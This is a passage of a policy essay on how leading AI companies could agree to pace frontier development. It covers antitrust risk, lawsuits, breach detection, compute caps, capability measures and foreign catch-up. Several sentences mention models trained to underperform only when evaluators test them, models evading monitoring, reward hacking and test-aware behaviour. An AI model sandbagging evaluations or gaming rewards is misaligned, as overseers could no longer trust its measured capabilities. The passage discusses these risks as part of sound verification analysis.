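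Several of the Chamber's experts favored a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would encourage modest cooperation on testing, but it wouldn't have prevented the *Buist* case, because it doesn't bind private plaintiffs.

Only Congress can remove that risk completely, either by permitting a slowdown or by requiring one. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill earlier in the year, but according to the *Buist* complaint, Congress had still enacted no exemption as of September. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies. Senator Banks's office (2026) has promoted a separate bill, written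 with Senator Adam Schiff, that would help AI companies share information about threats, including loss of control, but sharing that information is far short of agreeing on how fast to develop AI.

Felstead also suggests modeling a new law on existing protections for joint research. A 1984 law requires courts to weigh the effects of research ventures instead of condemning them outright, and ventures that notify the government are liable only for actual damages rather than triple damages. The 1984 law would suit a joint safety laboratory but not a pause, because it generally excludes agreements that restrict members' separate research.

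Felstead regards a legal duty to stop at specified levels of capability as the cleanest solution, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Two days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules that would include outside assessments and tests a model must pass before release, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Rules like these could delay a dangerous model without requiring companies to negotiate with their rivals.

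### A suit that asks for a halt

On November 12, four nonprofits asked a state court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit from developing or deploying new models, which the companies are afraid to agree to do among themselves. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). Their evidence includes cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that AI could destroy humanity, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

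The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint names five such practices, including recursive self-improvement and the development of artificial general intelligence. As of November 13, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

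Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business therefore face one suit for allegedly agreeing to slow down and another for refusing to stop. If the nonprofits won, the companies could obey without violating the Sherman Act, because a court order isn't an agreement between competitors. All five would have to stop together, and a judge could punish any that didn't. But the judge would first have to find that building advanced AI is unlawful or unfair, although Congress has chosen not to restrict it. Most judges would probably rather leave such a large decision to legislators.

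### What the law does to an agreement's stability

Courts don't enforce illegal contracts. If a company promised to pay its rivals for every unit of compute above its quota and then refused, the rivals couldn't sue for the money. The agreement would hold only as long as each company found it in its own interest to comply.

In the example near the beginning, secret training earns a cheater $2 billion a month and the collapse of the agreement costs it $10 billion, so the agreement holds if the others discover a breach within five months. Suppose a company expects to owe $4 billion in antitrust damages if the agreement continues. Breaking the agreement avoids those damages, so the cheater's loss falls to $6 billion and the others must discover the breach within three months. If the agreement were instead a government rule with a $10 billion fine, the cheater would lose $20 billion and the others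 would have ten months to discover the breach.

An exemption would remove the $4 billion liability and could make penalty clauses enforceable, but the companies would still have to negotiate the penalties and sue one another to collect them. A government rule can also require inspections and bind companies that would never have signed an agreement.

Antitrust law matters most at intermediate levels of danger, where companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing could end up either racing or pacing. To settle on pacing, they would normally talk to each other and make commitments, which is the conduct most likely to get them sued. When the danger is higher, a leader gains by slowing down alone, which is legal.

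## How fast a breach could be seen, and who stands outside an agreement

Someone has to notice when a company breaks the terms of a slowdown, whether those terms are set by contract, statute or court order. How long that takes depends on what the terms limit and who can look inside the companies, because companies build and use their best models well before they sell them.

### How far ahead the hidden models are

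Anthropic published detailed figures on December 4, 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text as it learns to do so. A later stage of training, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for doing tasks well. The paper also scores finished models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. The scores below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

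| Anthropic model | On sale by December 4? | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 | Yes | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.2 | Yes | 179.4 |
| Internal model of August 2026 | No | 175.8 |
| Internal model of September 2026 | No | 181.8 |
| Internal model of November 2026 | No | 186.3 |

Anthropic's internal model from September was better than Fable 5.2, the best model it sells. By December 4, at least nine weeks later, the company had still not released a model as good as the September one. Its newest internal model is 6.9 points ahead of Fable 5.2. The internal models gained 10.5 points between August and November, so at that pace the hidden lead equals about two months of progress.

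OpenAI's hidden lead looks about as long. Its unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732 on the company's own code, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast as from 2022 to 2025. At that rate, the gap equals about two months of progress. The real lead could be longer, since loss doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning.

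A rival that watched only public releases would therefore probably learn of a breach about two months late, or later if the cheater kept its best model hidden. In the earlier example of secret training, an agreement survives a delay of up to five months, or three if the companies also expect antitrust damages. Watching releases might not be enough under the three-month limit.

Outside evaluators could detect a breach sooner, but they may not be able to explain what they found. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, because that evidence might help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose the removal.

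That may be enough for an agreement, since rivals mainly need to know whether a company has complied. But METR also reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. If an evaluator's verdict were disputed, rivals would have to trust it without seeing the reasons.

### Four things an agreement could limit

An agreement could limit the compute used for one model, the compute used for research, how capable models may be, or when companies may release them. The delays in the next table are rough estimates. All except those in the last row assume that every company has admitted outside evaluators.

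| Limit | Who would notice a breach | Likely delay | Main way around it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute for one training run | Auditors who read the computing logs | Days to weeks | Better algorithms |
| Compute for research | Auditors who check how a company uses all its chips | About one reporting period | Mislabeled work and unrecorded chips |
| Measured capability | Evaluators who test unreleased models | Weeks after training | Models that underperform in tests |
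| Release | Anyone | The same day | Using the model internally |

A limit on training runs is the easiest kind to state. Suppose an H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A run of 10^26 operations would then take 100 days on 29,000 of these chips, or 10 days on 290,000. An auditor who checked the logs every day could stop either run before it finished, but one who got quarterly reports might learn of both too late.

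But such a limit could miss frontier models. Kaplan writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's and New York's AI safety laws. Anthropic has asked since June for a threshold of 10^25, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The largest models, Fable and Mythos, may have used more than 10^26, as the forum user Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*.

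A limit on research compute covers experiments as well as final training runs. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job and its purpose, and that independent auditors check the logs. In their illustration, the share of compute used to make models more capable falls from about two-thirds to one-fifth, and the share used to serve customers rises to about half. Companies' research would slow, but they could earn more from their existing models.

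Dean and Larsen admit that basic logging would not withstand a determined cheater, but they think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company with a 15% allowance could secretly use 21%. This would give it an advantage, but a much smaller one than going back to using two-thirds.

Auditors would also have to distinguish safety research from capability research, though the two often overlap. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by a forecasting group, suggests that companies publish nearly everything they do with their safety compute. A company that used that compute to improve its models would then pay for the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. But publication could discourage useful safety work on secret production systems, so the group would allow some exceptions.

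Even limits that don't mention compute may need these logs. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that without them, a company could do forbidden research on chips that nobody was watching. Anthropic has taken a first step with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes reporting how the company divides its compute, how much of its research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its AI agents. It includes a snapshot of all three measures, and the company plans to let embedded evaluators monitor them.

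### Measuring capability instead of compute

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggests pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress. He wants developers to agree on limits they won't cross until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Evaluators could measure the loss before reinforcement learning begins and catch a breach before the company had a finished product.

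Kaplan objects that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. OpenAI's own models illustrate this.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the agreement would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss indicates its minimum capability, but not how much more capable it could become.

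Loss is also easy to manipulate. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick, but companies could find subtler ones at little cost, because customers don't pay for low loss.

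A capability score is harder to manipulate because a company has more to lose by weakening its finished product. The company could still train an unreleased model to do badly only when evaluators test it. The AI Futures Project thinks evaluators could often detect this by retraining the model on the relevant tasks. However, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

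Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Among four recent Claude models, the ones with stronger pretraining behaved better in Anthropic's tests. This evidence is weak because the best-behaved model was also the most aware that Anthropic was testing it. Kaplan therefore prefers to combine loss with capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up research.

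A limit on releases would be easy to police, but developers could still use internal models to help build the next ones. Amodei therefore proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model for this work. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait and has postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how much delay each of these steps would cause. A 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. A 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if companies kept to it throughout. The six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue. Dean and Larsen expect about a year's delay from a 15% limit on capability research compute. All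 these estimates depend on an uncertain forecast of how quickly AI will speed up its own development.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would ideally combine a waiting period with a compute limit. The compute limit slows research immediately, while the waiting period matters more once AI does most of the work.

### What two years would do to a fixed compute cap

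Better algorithms and data let companies build an equally capable model with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, after two years under a fixed cap of 10^26 operations, a model trained at the cap would match one that needed 3.6 × 10^27 operations at the start, or 36 times as much compute.

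To keep capability where it was, the parties would have to lower the cap as efficiency improved. The next table shows the reductions needed at several rates of improvement.

| Efficiency gain per year | Gain after two years | Cap needed after two years | H100s that could reach it in 100 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 times | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 1.9 times | 3.5 times | 2.8 × 10^25 | 8,200 |
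| 3 times | 9 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 |
| 6 times | 36 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 |
| 10 times | 100 times | 10^24 | 290 |

A lower cap is harder to police because a run that breaks it can use fewer chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world's AI computing power in May at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, most of it outside the frontier labs. A run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 0.15% of that, or 29,000 chips, for 100 days. Inspectors might find that many chips in one place, but a smaller run that needed only 800 would be much easier to hide.

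A fixed cap could still slow progress. Suppose companies would otherwise use four times as much compute per model each year, while efficiency improves sixfold a year. Their models would improve as if compute grew 24-fold a year without the cap and sixfold with it. If every doubling adds the same amount of capability, progress would continue at 56% of its former speed. But Anthropic has advanced the frontier with models below 10^26 FLOP, so a cap at that level might slow it much less.

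The sixfold rate is very uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. However, none of the runs used more than 10^19 operations or included reinforcement learning.

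Larger models may gain more from the same discovery. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments in which the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was about 6 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10^15 operations and 28 times as efficient at 10^17. If much of the measured progress came from using such methods at ever larger scales, progress would slow once companies stopped increasing compute.

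*My picture of the present in AI* points out that efficiency gains also depend on experiments, which need their own compute. A cap on the size of a single training run wouldn't prevent those experiments, and might free more compute for them. A limit on all capability research would also slow the search for better methods.

AI could instead raise the rate by taking over more of the research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects this to speed up progress even if training runs don't get much bigger. The faster fall in OpenAI's loss fits that expectation, but 机器之心 notes that METR found no equal acceleration in capability scores. A fixed cap therefore needs frequent review, and the reviewers would need to know about algorithms that companies prefer to keep secret.

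### Outsiders who copy the leaders

A developer outside the agreement can overtake the members without breaking any promise. Many outsiders release open-weight models, which anyone can download and continue to train, so an advance by one soon becomes available to the others. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. If American developers stopped completely, Chinese developers would close that gap in the same time at their present speed.

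They probably couldn't keep up that speed, because they learn partly from the leaders. The AI Futures Project attributes much of China's progress to algorithms discovered in America and to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. If the lead is six months, that implies China would progress at about half its present speed.

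A slowdown by the leaders would therefore probably slow Chinese developers considerably but not stop them. The effect would be delayed, because a developer that relied on distillation could keep improving for a while by learning from models the leaders had already released.

American controls on chip exports could slow Chinese developers further, but would become less effective as efficiency improved. With sixfold yearly gains, a company with one-sixth of a leader's compute could match the leader's best current model next year. backslashN worries that if frontier models need so little compute, developers with unmonitored chips may soon be able to train dangerous models once the leaders' algorithms become public.

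Amodei supports three bills in Congress that would tighten chip controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists them as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Tighter controls could allow more time for a slowdown, but they might make China less willing to join one.

### The case for starting at home

The AI Futures Project argues that the United States should slow its own companies without waiting for China. The government could begin with a short pause in which companies used all their compute to serve customers. It could then require them to devote at least 70% of their compute to customers and 25% to published safety research, leaving up to 5% for capability research. Inspectors would gain experience that would be useful in a later international agreement.

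Government limits on American AI development would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have fewer advances to copy or steal. American labs can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so the leader in a race might soon have its best model stolen. If the labs improved their security while they slowed down, the United States could end up with a longer effective lead. If China came close to overtaking the United States, the US government could lift the limits.

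The group estimates that this could gain about a year. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, which would require an international agreement. A domestic slowdown would then be most useful for gaining time to negotiate.

The end of a slowdown could itself be dangerous. Larsen and colleagues warn that if companies keep finding better algorithms but can't use them, a company that breaks the limit can jump ahead quickly. If the limit is on research compute, a company could similarly jump ahead by returning its chips to capability research. The longer the slowdown lasts, the bigger the jump could be, so inspectors would have less time to catch a breach.

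### What present delays could support

Current delays in detecting a breach seem short enough to support some limits among American companies, though this is only an inference. A limit on releases could begin immediately because rivals would see a breach the same day, but it would do little about dangerous models inside the companies.

A waiting period or a limit on research compute could probably hold for six to twelve months if evaluators in every leading company checked logs and unreleased models at least monthly. A month's delay in detecting a breach is well within the five months in the earlier example, though Fudenberg and Koh's models don't give an exact limit because it depends on a hazard that nobody has measured. Outsiders would need roughly six months to catch up at their present speed, and twelve months allows for them to slow down.

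Anthropic and OpenAI are the two companies that have committed to embedded evaluators. An agreement between them alone would leave Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business free to overtake them.

A fixed cap of 10^26 operations would be easy to check but would probably restrain companies too little. A cap that fell sixfold a year would restrain them more, until it became so low that inspectors could no longer find the chips needed to exceed it.

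An agreement with China could not yet rely on evaluators inside companies on both sides. Each country would depend on public releases and its own intelligence services. A delay of several months in detecting a breach could be as long as the lead that the cheater was trying to erase. For now, the two governments could probably sustain a limit on releases or an exchange of incident reports. The AI Futures Project thinks a limit on research would need new equipment to monitor chips and a way to find undeclared data centers.
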